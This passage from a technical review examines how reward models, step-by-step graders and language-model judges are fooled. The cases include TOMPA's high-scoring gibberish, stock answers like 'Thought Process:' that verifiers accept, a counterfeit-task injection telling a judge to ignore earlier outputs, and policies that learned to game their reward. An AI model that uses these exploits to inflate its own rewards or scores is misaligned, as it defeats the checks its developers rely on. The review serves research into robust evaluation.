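Disagreement between the two reward models is a useful sign of bad quality only when it is large. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and true quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among Adv-RM's answers (−0.70). They acknowledge that the method can't find a bad answer that both reward models score highly.

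### Deliberate search compared with ordinary overoptimization

The synthetic test followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model. The target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the gold model's labels. An attack succeeded if the target scored the adversarial answer above an alternative and the gold model scored it below that alternative.

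For comparison, the researchers trained a policy on the target's score for 150 steps, three times the number that gave the best results. On 128 test prompts, this overoptimization produced a successful attack 7.6% of the time, while Adv-RM succeeded every time. Similar answers can meet this criterion by chance, so the researchers also used a stricter one, which required the gold score to be at least 1.96 standard deviations below that of ordinary answers. Overoptimization then succeeded 1.3% of the time, and Adv-RM still succeeded every time.

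The overtrained policy's answers were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The two policies started from the same language model and had the same target, so the difference comes from what the researchers rewarded. However, Adv-RM had an advantage because it generated four answers per prompt and the researchers kept the one with the greatest disagreement.

### Adv-RM against three public reward models

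Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading public reward models, two of them from NVIDIA, where most of the team worked. Four annotators compared each adversarial answer with an ordinary one, without knowing which method had produced it. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 405B, also judged the pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which the attacked model scored the adversarial answer higher and the judge preferred the ordinary one.

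| Target | Second reward model | Weakness found | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Answers that repeat the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Unreleased NVIDIA model | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Answers without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

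The paper's headline figure is a success rate of over 80%. When people judge the answers, the rate is above 80% for two of the three targets and just below it for the third. Each of these rates comes from about 50 answers and has a standard error of up to 6 points, so the difference between 79% and 83% means little.

The 24% for Llama 405B is harder to dismiss. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial answers can fool language-model judges too, and a burst of gibberish is easy to miss in a long, otherwise sensible text. The two judges also disagree about other attacks. When the researchers attacked the Skywork model by replacing words with synonyms, DeepSeek-R1 rated 56% of the attempts as successes and Llama 405B rated 2%. The human ratings are the best evidence, and they show a clear advantage over plain overoptimization, which succeeded 18% to 24% of the time.

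Some weaknesses are also more serious than others. An answer that only repeats the question is useless, but an answer without punctuation may still be correct and readable. A success in this experiment means that people preferred the ordinary answer, and some of the answers they rejected were far from nonsense.

Training the attacker took about 12 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. A university group or a small company could run this. Each of the three targets had a different weakness for the attacker to find.

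### TOMPA: scrambling the text before scoring

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA) to produce text that is obviously not an answer. TOMPA guides its search using only the target reward model's scores, so it doesn't need a second reward model.

An attacking model that starts from fluent text rarely writes gibberish, so TOMPA scrambles its text before the reward model reads it. A language model outputs a list of numbers, each of which stands for an entry in its vocabulary. TOMPA uses a fixed rule to change which entry each number stands for, so a fluent answer from the attacking model reaches the reward model as nonsense.

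At each training step, the attacking model writes eight answers to each of 64 prompts. TOMPA converts the answers, pairs them with the original prompts and collects their scores. GRPO then trains the attacking model on these scores, without a KL penalty. The conversion rule never changes, so scores improve only because the attacking model learns which words turn into high-scoring nonsense.

Zhang and colleagues tried two rules. One keeps the token numbers but looks them up in another model's vocabulary. For example, when the target was Llama-based, the attacking model was Qwen3-8B, and token 5,000 is a different piece of text in Qwen's vocabulary than in Llama's. The other rule shuffles the vocabulary once at random, with an attacking model that uses the same vocabulary as the target.

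The attacks were tested on 100 new prompts, with eight answers per prompt. An answer succeeded if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Both target models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and the Llama-based one was also used in the rewording attack.

| | Llama-based target: mean score | Above GPT-5 | Qwen-based target: mean score | Above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
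| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, other model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt was to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. GPT-5's story scored +30.63 on the Llama-based target. TOMPA's answer repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with punctuation and fragments of text in several languages, and scored +43.75.

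The failures on the Qwen-based target were concentrated on a few prompts. With the shuffled vocabulary, 57 of the 800 answers scored no higher than GPT-5's, and 48 of those came from six prompts on which all eight answers failed. An attacker gains little by trying several answers on those six prompts, but at least one answer succeeded on each of the other 94.

### The effect of length

The attacking model could write up to 2,048 tokens. For the Llama-based target and the attack with another model's vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues cut the answers short at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each piece. The shortest pieces had negative scores on average. Longer ones had modest positive scores, but the average was still only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's. Adding the last 256 tokens raised it to more than +30.

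The researchers conclude that the high score depends on the length of the sequence. It may also depend on how the sequence ends, because cutting an answer short also removes its ending. Training rewarded only complete answers, so the attacking model had no reason to make shorter pieces score well. A limit of 1,792 tokens would have stopped these answers, but an attacker who knew about the limit could train the model to work within it. The experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

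### What does a gap of 26 points mean?

With the shuffled vocabulary, TOMPA's answers scored 26.3 points more on average than GPT-5's. Both averages cover the same prompts, so the arbitrary offset for each prompt cancels out. If the scores are still on the scale of the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds that a person would prefer the gibberish are

exp(26.3) ≈ 260 billion to 1.

The attack with another model's vocabulary had the smaller gap, 16.2 points, which corresponds to odds of about 10 million to 1. On the Qwen-based target, the two attacks' average gaps correspond to odds of about 6,200 to 1 and 800 to 1.

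No preference data could justify such odds. OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of one point. If Skywork's training data had included a comparison between this sort of gibberish and a good answer, the loss on that pair would have been about 26, compared with 0.69 for a model that scored both answers the same. Training would have corrected such an error quickly, so the data probably contained few or no such comparisons. The 26-point gap is therefore a badly wrong extrapolation to text unlike anything the reward model was trained on.

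Zhang and colleagues call this a fundamental vulnerability in using reward models as optimization targets. That is too strong for ordinary RLHF. With a KL penalty weight of 0.05, an extra 26.3 points can offset at most 26.3 / 0.05 = 526 nats of improbability under the original policy. Over 2,048 tokens, that is about 0.26 nats per token, so the original policy would have to give nearly every token of the gibberish a probability of about 77%. The repeated fragments may be that predictable once the pattern is established, but a switch between several languages and programming terms is not. Even with no penalty, an ordinary policy would have to reach the gibberish without TOMPA's scrambling.

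### The studies count success differently

Adv-RM and TOMPA both have success rates of 100% in some tests, but they define success differently. TOMPA's answers had to outscore GPT-5's on the target reward model, while Adv-RM's only had to outscore an ordinary answer from a much smaller model. Bukharin and colleagues had people check that Adv-RM's winning answers were worse, but Zhang and colleagues relied on TOMPA's text being obvious gibberish, which is reasonable for the examples they print.

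TOMPA's criterion also depends on a single GPT-5 answer per prompt. On the Qwen-based target, 1% of the random strings outscored GPT-5's answers even though random strings averaged −7.94. This can happen only if the target gave a few of GPT-5's answers very low scores. The effect is small compared with success rates above 90%.

### Why do random tokens fail?

Random tokens scored poorly on the Llama-based target, averaging −3.42 and never beating GPT-5, so the reward model doesn't simply give high scores to anything unfamiliar. Before training, fluent answers scrambled by the shuffled vocabulary averaged even lower, at −18.15, with a success rate of 1.1%. After training, the score under the same scrambling rule was +43.78.

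High-scoring gibberish is very rare, and a search can find it only by using the score as a guide. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so the number of possible strings of 2,048 tokens has more than 10,000 digits. A few hundred random samples reveal almost nothing about the highest-scoring strings. Reinforcement learning can build a high-scoring string gradually by finding a fragment that raises the score slightly, producing it more often, and adding to it. TOMPA's answers are full of repeated fragments, which this process would be expected to produce and random sampling almost never does.

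So if a developer tests a reward model on thousands of random strings and they score low, that is no evidence that a search for high-scoring nonsense would fail.

### Why didn't a high RewardBench rank help?

The answers in RewardBench 2 are all readable, so two reward models could rank every one of them identically and still give completely different scores to a page of scrambled code. The difference would not show up in the benchmark results, or in the preference data if that contains only answers that a language model or a person might plausibly write.

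Adv-RM gives some direct evidence that a reward model's robustness can change with little change in its benchmark score. When Bukharin and colleagues retrained a reward model on examples from the attack, later attacks became much less successful, while the model's score on the first RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

The rewording attack in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* allows a rough comparison of high- and low-ranked models. On the harmlessness pairs, it reversed 41% of the correct rankings for the Skywork model, which scored 87% on RewardBench 2 in that study. It reversed 53% for Beaver-7B, a safety-trained model that scored 28%, but only 31% for a model that scored 42% and that other researchers had poisoned with a backdoor. Four reward models are too few to establish a trend, but the one most robust to rewording was not the highest-ranked. TOMPA and Adv-RM targeted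 models near the top of the ranking, so their results don't show how well the attacks work on low-ranked models.

### What each level of access is worth

An attacker who has a reward model's weights can compute gradients, but there is only weak evidence that gradients help much. Kwa and colleagues gained less than three points with them. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter process reward models, which score reasoning step by step. A gradient-guided token search largely failed on both, while reinforcement learning using only the scores drove one of them to its maximum reward. A better gradient search might succeed more often, but the most extreme results so far, TOMPA's, came from a method that would work just as well through a hosted service, without the weights.

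A search can find errors in a reward model's scores even when it was designed for another purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this happening with Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a chatbot give unsafe answers. The search used a reward model to measure how unsafe each answer was. Some of the prompts it found got past the chatbot's safeguards, but others produced answers that the reward model wrongly scored as unsafe.

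Publishing the weights helps attacks like these mainly by allowing unlimited private queries. TOMPA scores 512 answers at each training step and 80,000 in one pass through its 10,000 training prompts, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Anyone who downloads the model can run all of these queries on private hardware and repeat the attack with a new scrambling rule whenever the last one works poorly.

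On a hosted service, the time an attack takes depends on the rate limit. Getting 80,000 scores takes 22 hours at one per second but 80 days at 1,000 per day, in which case an attacker would probably give up or open more accounts. Large query counts are normal in this kind of research. In *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on models that the attacker can only query, eleven search methods used 381,284 queries in total, and a twelfth, which changes individual characters, used 633,022.

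A limit on scores strict enough to stop TOMPA would also make the service useless for its main purpose, because an honest developer who uses GRPO with the same settings needs exactly as many. The host would have to tell the two apart by content. That would be fairly easy with TOMPA, which submits tens of thousands of pages of gibberish, as few honest customers do. Adv-RM's answers would be harder to spot because some are readable, and a policy in the middle of ordinary training also produces repetitive or badly punctuated text.

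Some attacks need so few scores that almost any limit would allow them. Testing all five pairs of warnings and endorsements on one pair of answers takes 12 scores, including two for the original answers. An attacker could also run a search that needs many scores on a public reward model, then submit only the finished answers to a private one. This works only if the two models share flaws, and Adv-RM's attacks transferred weakly or not at all.

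## Are step-by-step graders and language-model judges harder to fool?

Researchers have fooled both process reward models and language-model judges, often with a short, readable phrase instead of gibberish. The strongest judges of 2026 resist simple tricks well, but no known study has tested them against the attacks that worked best on earlier judges.

### How these graders produce a reward

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, given the question and the earlier steps. Reinforcement learning usually needs one reward per solution, so the developer has to combine the step scores. Tiwari and colleagues tested open-weight process reward models for mathematics from two developers. Skywork's models estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the researchers used the last score as the reward. Qwen's model looks for the first error, so they used the lowest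 score. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, the reward is 0.7 by the Skywork rule and 0.2 by the Qwen rule.

A language-model judge is a general language model given a prompt template, a fixed set of instructions with gaps for the question and the answer. Its verdict may be a mark out of ten, a choice between two answers, or a YES or NO. For mathematics and other questions with known answers, the template often includes a reference answer, and the policy receives a reward of 1 for YES and 0 for NO. Researchers call a judge used this way a verifier.

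There are good reasons to expect these graders to be harder to fool than an ordinary reward model. A process reward model can mark down the exact step where a solution goes wrong, even if the conclusion sounds right. A verifier only has to determine whether an answer matches the reference, not predict what people would like. A judge can write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

### Process reward models under three levels of pressure

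Tiwari and colleagues first tested fixed edits. They had GPT-4o change worked problems in eight ways, then measured how much the scores, which run from 0 to 1, moved on a 7-billion-parameter model from each developer. Rewording, lengthening, shortening or reordering a solution without changing the mathematics lowered the average score by at most 0.04. The other four edits damage the solution or its link to the question, so a good grader's scores should change substantially.

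| Edit | Qwen, average change | Skywork, average change |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the question changed, solution left alone | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Qwen's model heavily penalized solutions whose numbers didn't match the question, but its scores hardly changed when there was no question. The results for swapped questions are unclear. Tiwari and colleagues write that the Skywork model usually penalized them and Qwen's mostly missed them, but their averages show the opposite. Some of the added assumptions look harmless, such as a remark that two numbers are greater than 20, so a small drop in score isn't always a mistake.

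For the second level, the researchers optimized text, searching for strings of up to 100 tokens that raise the scores of wrong solutions to problems from the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. Unlike GCG, which swaps one token at a time, this search starts with a weighted mix of all tokens at every position, then follows the gradient while gradually forcing each mix down to a single token. On Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, a string found using eight solutions raised the average score of eight new ones from 0.31 to 0.92. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and on Qwen's model it fell from 0.29 to 0.25. The successful strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus".

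The rule for combining scores may explain part of the difference. A string at the end of a solution directly affects the last score, which is the only score that counts for the Skywork models. With Qwen's model, one bad step keeps the reward low unless the string changes that step's score. The rule can't explain why the larger Skywork model resisted the attack, though, and eight solutions are a small sample.

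For the third level, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems with GRPO, using only a grader's scores as the reward. With the small Skywork model as the grader, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen's model, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The abstract's figures, rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combine the two runs.

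The experiment shows that a policy can earn near-perfect rewards while solving almost none of the problems. We can't tell from it how much a perfect grader would have improved the policy, because AIME problems are very hard for such a small policy and no comparison run rewarded correct answers.

### Do these graders reward fluency?

To find out what the Skywork model had rewarded, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems while keeping the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. Style therefore accounts for

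(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

of the gain. Rewording ordinary solutions had cost only 0.02 on the larger Skywork model, so the policy had probably learned a style that the grader favours. The other 57% survived rewording, but it is hardly a sign of better mathematics, since the policy still failed nearly all of its training problems.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. That fits the Skywork run well but Qwen's model less well, because a pure fluency detector would not deduct 0.85 points for mismatched numbers. Qwen's model gave a full score to the stock sentence because the sentence contains no error, and the combined score did not require the solution to make any progress. The researchers recommend adding a check on the final answer, which would have given that sentence no reward, but they did not test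 it.

### Stock phrases that judges mark as correct

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a very similar failure in a language-model judge. While they were training a 7-billion-parameter policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the verifier, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, 94% of its answers were just "Thought Process:", and the verifier marked about 90% of all its answers correct.

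This run had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. If we ignore the run's rescaling of rewards, a reward of 1 outweighs that penalty for any answer that the original policy would write with probability above e^(−100). A stock phrase of a few tokens is far more likely than that. Ordinary training can easily reach a phrase like this one, although it would almost never reach the gibberish that TOMPA finds.

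Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty answers on five sets of questions, about 18,000 questions in all. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step," so every YES was a false positive.

| Judge | Weights | Average false positives | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Open | 80.6% | 95.1% |
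| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Open | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Open | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Closed | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | Open | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | Closed | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Claude did worst on a single blank space, which it marked correct for 57.7% of the questions in a set of school competition problems. The closed judges did better on average than the large open ones, but none was safe to use as the only source of reward.

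A list of banned phrases would not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to their openers, and found "Let's do this step by step." GPT-4o accepted this phrase as an answer to 50% of the problems in a grade-school arithmetic set.

### A more accurate verifier can be easier to exploit

Developers use judges as verifiers because simple rules reject too many good answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 99% of the answers accepted by rule-based mathematics checkers were correct, but that the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers, often because of the format. The researchers built a hybrid in which a judge rechecks every answer the rules reject. With an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the hybrid produced a policy that averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared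 with 55.0% for rules alone.

They then fine-tuned the judge. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But after about 450 training steps, the policy learned to submit a single character such as "{" or a long string of gibberish. The reward rose sharply while quality, as judged by GPT-4o, collapsed. The rules didn't prevent this because the hybrid sends every answer they reject to the judge.

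GPT-4o's results in Zhao and colleagues' tests show that it is an imperfect judge. However, it agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers, and the policy's benchmark results also fell.

Huang and colleagues tested both versions of the judge on fixed attacks. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of misleading prefixes from 22% to 35% but halved that of gibberish. The version without fine-tuning also accepted bare symbols 24% of the time, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this. A training run without exploits may therefore only mean that the policy didn't find the weakness.

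xVerify, a verifier that gives its verdict without first writing any reasoning, was much harder to fool. Huang and colleagues tested two versions against six representative attacks, and no attack succeeded more than 1.1% of the time against either. When they used the larger version in a full training run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They suggest that written reasoning gives an attacker more to steer. But the verifiers were also trained differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

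Zhao and colleagues tested reasoning more directly by having the same judges reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts. Reasoning did not reliably protect judges of that generation. The average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

### Constant answers that won benchmarks in 2024

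An earlier attack targeted the template itself. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model", a program that gives the same answer to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which used GPT-4 to compare each answer with a reference model's, the null model had a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry at the time, which came from a real language model. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

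Constant answers that praised themselves or told GPT-4, the judge, which answer to choose had win rates below 1%. The successful answer imitated the template. It closed the field that contained it, told the judge to ignore the outputs above, and then supplied a fake task, "Output nothing", with two empty outputs. GPT-4 tended to choose the first of these equally good outputs. Zheng and colleagues had arranged the labels so that this choice favoured the null model, and the attack also worked when the benchmark swapped the order of the answers.

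This text alone had a win rate of 59.5%, or 76.8% after the correction for length. The researchers raised the corrected rate to 86.5% by adding a nonsense prefix. They changed the prefix at random and kept the changes that made GPT-4 more likely to pick the null model.

They also tested two defences, and both failed. A filter for improbable text didn't catch the counterfeit task because it reads like normal text. Hiding the template's exact wording didn't stop the attack either. Against a Llama 3 judge, an attack developed on paraphrased templates still had a length-corrected win rate of 92.1% on the original.

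### How do the judges of 2026 do?

The closest recent test is in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026). Subramanian added a "note to the evaluator" to the worse answer in each pair and counted how many correct verdicts this reversed. All the judges had instructions to ignore claims about grading. The note reversed 2.3% of correct verdicts for GPT-5.6 and Claude Haiku 5.5, 1.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. It reversed 77.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight judge. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because the note counted against the answer that contained it.

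The large judges did well in these tests, but the results don't show that the attacks of 2024 and 2025 no longer work. A fixed note is more like the plain commands that GPT-4 already resisted in 2024 than like the counterfeit task. Subramanian also did not optimize the notes against each judge or test empty answers.

Strong judges are also sensitive to presentation. Fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every large judge in Subramanian's study, including Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed most verdicts. Subramanian also had two of the judges, GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5, separately check whether the rewrites changed the answers' content. The effect of tone was about as large among the rewrites that both models found unchanged in content.

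Attacks that adapt to the judge do better than fixed ones, though the evidence comes from older models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that reasoning judges produced better policies than non-reasoning ones. But with enough training, a policy built on the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an adaptive search fooled single judges up to 73.8% of the time. Committees of five to seven different models cut the rate to 19–27%, which is still too high for a training reward.

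### Where the errors come from

Gaps in the training data cause some of these failures, as they do in scalar reward models. The best evidence is that extra training data made one verifier harder to fool. An earlier team had built the verifier by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded answers. It accepted only 1.1% of Zhao and colleagues' empty answers, compared with 12.6% for the original model under a different prompt. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 solutions to the training data, each cut off after its first sentence and labeled NO, and the rate fell to 0.1%. The new data contained none of the test phrases, and the verifier still agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did.

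The repair doesn't stop every attack. When *AdvJudge-Zero* applied the same recipe to another judge, 15.0% of a different set of attack strings still succeeded. Training on a more varied set of attacks reduced the success rate to 10.0%.

Other failures come from the template, a set of written instructions that a scalar reward model does not have. Zhao and colleagues suspected that large judges were solving the question themselves and comparing the reference with their own solution instead of the submitted answer. When they deleted the question from the template, the 72-billion-parameter judge's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on competition problems. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers match.

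Different templates may also explain a conflict between studies. Huang and colleagues found that their attacks succeeded only 1.2% of the time on average against the same 72-billion-parameter judge. The questions and some of the attacks also differed, but a judge's false-positive rate means little without the prompt used to measure it.

A third cause is that a judge is a language model trained to follow instructions, and it receives the answer it grades in the same text as its real instructions. The counterfeit task had a length-corrected win rate of 76.8% with GPT-4 as the judge, but only 2.9% with Llama 3 8B and 0.4% with Llama 3 70B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models were less vulnerable because they were worse at following instructions. But random search raised the rate above 95% with both Llama judges.

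A scalar reward model has no instructions for an answer to override, though phrases that endorse the answer can still raise its score. Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text. The note to the evaluator reversed none of one model's verdicts and 49% of another's, so removing the written verdict is not enough to stop this kind of attack.

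### How much do published weights matter?

Access to weights matters less for attacking these graders and judges than for attacking scalar reward models. Of the main attacks in this section, only Tiwari and colleagues' gradient search needed the weights, and it worked well only on the smallest grader. Anyone can enter "Solution" into a closed judge without access to its weights. Zhao and colleagues found their phrases while training against an open-weight model, but the same phrases worked on GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

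Finding the constant answers required only paid access to GPT-4. For AlpacaEval, the random search ran for 384 steps on ten public instructions, or at least 3,840 verdicts. The search against the Llama judges, which the researchers ran on their own hardware, took 8,192 steps on eight instructions, or at least 65,536 verdicts. Published weights make such long searches cheap and private, but the shorter search against GPT-4 was enough to beat every verified entry on the leaderboard.

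Many judges are just a published prompt and a commercial model that anyone can rent. An attacker can rebuild such a judge exactly, without access to the weights, and test attacks on it before submitting an answer. A developer who relies on the judge can change the prompt or add other judges, but can't retrain the model unless the provider offers fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues' most effective fix required retraining, which they could do because Qwen had published the weights.

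## Do the flaws of a public reward model spread to other systems?

Language models trained with a flawed reward model pick up its flaws. It is much less clear whether an answer that fools a public reward model would also fool a private one, because hardly anyone has tested this. Someone could also deliberately alter a reward model before publishing it. A small amount of bad training data is enough, and the model's benchmark scores may barely change.

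### Policies learn the reward model's tastes

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models for summarization and for a helpful assistant, then optimized policies against them. Policies tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those tuned for overall quality wrote summaries that were too long. The assistant overused stock answer formats. Combining several reward models didn't eliminate these flaws because they all rewarded them.

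Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tracked a bias that is easy to count, the needless use of the word "AI". They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", it wrote either helpful, safe answers that kept mentioning AI or unhelpful or harmful answers that didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers, and the researchers paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. In 41% of the pairs only the better answer contained the word "AI", and in 0.1% only the worse one did.

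A reward model trained on these pairs learned to reward the word "AI" itself. When two answers had similar content, it scored the one with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. PPO with this reward model raised the share of the Qwen model's answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%.

The bias also spread to two policies that had never been tampered with, though the effect was much smaller. The researchers trained new reward models on the same pairs and used them to train these policies with PPO. By the time answer quality peaked, the share of answers mentioning AI had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% for the other.

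### Why four unbiased reward models made the bias worse

Hahm and colleagues tested whether using an independent public reward model avoids this problem. They tried four that do well on RewardBench and had not seen the tampered data: Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, SARM, URM and QRM. In the keyword test, which compares answers with similar content, all four usually preferred the version without "AI". But when they picked answers from the tampered policy in best-of-n sampling, the share of answers mentioning AI rose with n.

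| Reward model | Keyword test: "AI" version preferred | Best-of-n: mean score with "AI" | Best-of-n: mean score without "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

Both results can be true because the keyword test holds quality fixed and best-of-n sampling does not. In the keyword test, mentioning AI lowered an answer's score on the Skywork model by 4.5 points. In best-of-n sampling, the answers that mentioned AI were also far better, and they scored 31 points higher despite the word. If the two effects add up, the difference in quality raised scores by about 36 points, eight times the penalty for the word.

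The reward models were right to prefer those answers, since many of the alternatives told users to do harmful things. People preferred them too. In a survey covering about 1,000 prompts, the best answer contained "AI" and the worst did not in 36% of cases, while the reverse was true in only 1.3%. A reward model that copied human judgement perfectly would therefore have amplified the bias too. The flaw was in the policy, and a single score for overall quality could not remove it.

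Best-of-n selection amplifies this kind of bias quickly. If a share p of the answers are biased and always outscore the rest, the probability of picking a biased answer is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 45% and n = 4, this probability is 91%. In a version of the experiment that had no trigger phrase and used a reward model trained on the policy's own answers, the measured share of biased answers rose from 45% to 82% at n = 4 and to 97% at n = 16.

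The same method amplified promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, as well as sexist and militarist propaganda. However, the researchers deliberately built the link between bias and quality into the policy. The bias did not grow when they made biased and unbiased answers equally good, but even a slight difference in quality tripled it, from 11% to 33%. They leave open whether ordinary training ever produces such a link.

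### Three "robust" reward models also failed

Hahm and colleagues also tested three designs meant to resist reward hacking. InfoRM is trained to discard information about an answer that doesn't help predict the preference label. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds training pairs in which the losing answer belongs to a different prompt. The researchers trained all three on the tampered preference pairs, whereas the other four were independent downloads.

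In the keyword test, the three reward models preferred the "AI" version 87%, 97% and 63% of the time, so only RRM was less biased than the ordinary reward model. After PPO training, the WARM policy mentioned AI in every answer and beat the starting policy more than 90% of the time. InfoRM and RRM kept the bias to at most 59% and 67%, but their policies' win rates reached only 64% and 70%.

This failure is unsurprising because the word almost always went with the better answer in the training pairs. The word was useful for predicting the label, so InfoRM's training objective did not favor discarding it. Averaging several reward models could not remove the association because they had all learned it.

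### How many projects share the same reward models?

If many developers train on the same reward model, its flaws could appear in all their products. There is no known count of how many do. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) write that practitioners "routinely download open RMs from public model hubs", but give no figures.

Research is somewhat concentrated on the same reward models. The AI-keyword experiment, the TOMPA attack and Puri and Prakash's study all used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. But researchers pick top-ranked models because they make good test subjects, so their choices are weak evidence of which reward models companies use in training. Download counts wouldn't be conclusive either, because many downloads never lead to a training run.

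### Does an answer that fools one reward model fool another?

An attack developed on a public reward model works on a private one only if the two make the same errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the error that all models share from the error specific to each. For two models, the scores are

- model 1: q + c + u₁
- model 2: q + c + u₂

where q is the answer's true quality, c is the shared error, and u₁ and u₂ are the models' own errors. A search on model 1 finds answers for which c + u₁ is large, but only c carries over to model 2. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large in both models, an error of 10 points on model 1 comes with an average error of 10ρ on model 2, where

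ρ = Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(u)).

If ρ is 0.2, only 2 of the 10 points carry over. Nobody knows ρ for a public and a private reward model, and a value measured on ordinary answers might not hold for gibberish.

The main reason to expect reward models to share errors is a common origin. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that developers often fine-tune several reward models from one base model, so their errors may be correlated. To measure this effect, Eisenstein and colleagues trained five base models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, then made five reward models from each. For a given task and size, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data.

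The researchers then had one reward model choose the best of n answers and the others score its choice. Reward models with the same base model overrated the chosen answers too. Those with a different base model scored them significantly lower, and the gap remained at the largest size, 3 billion parameters. Given 16 answers, two reward models with different base models picked different answers as the best more than half the time.

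A common base model helps errors to transfer, but changing only the base model's random seed prevents some of this. A large lab's private reward model probably differs from a public one in its base model, preference data and size, so it should share even fewer errors with it. But even the models with different seeds shared a bias toward long summaries and stock formats, which suggests that this bias comes from the data.

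### The few direct tests of transfer

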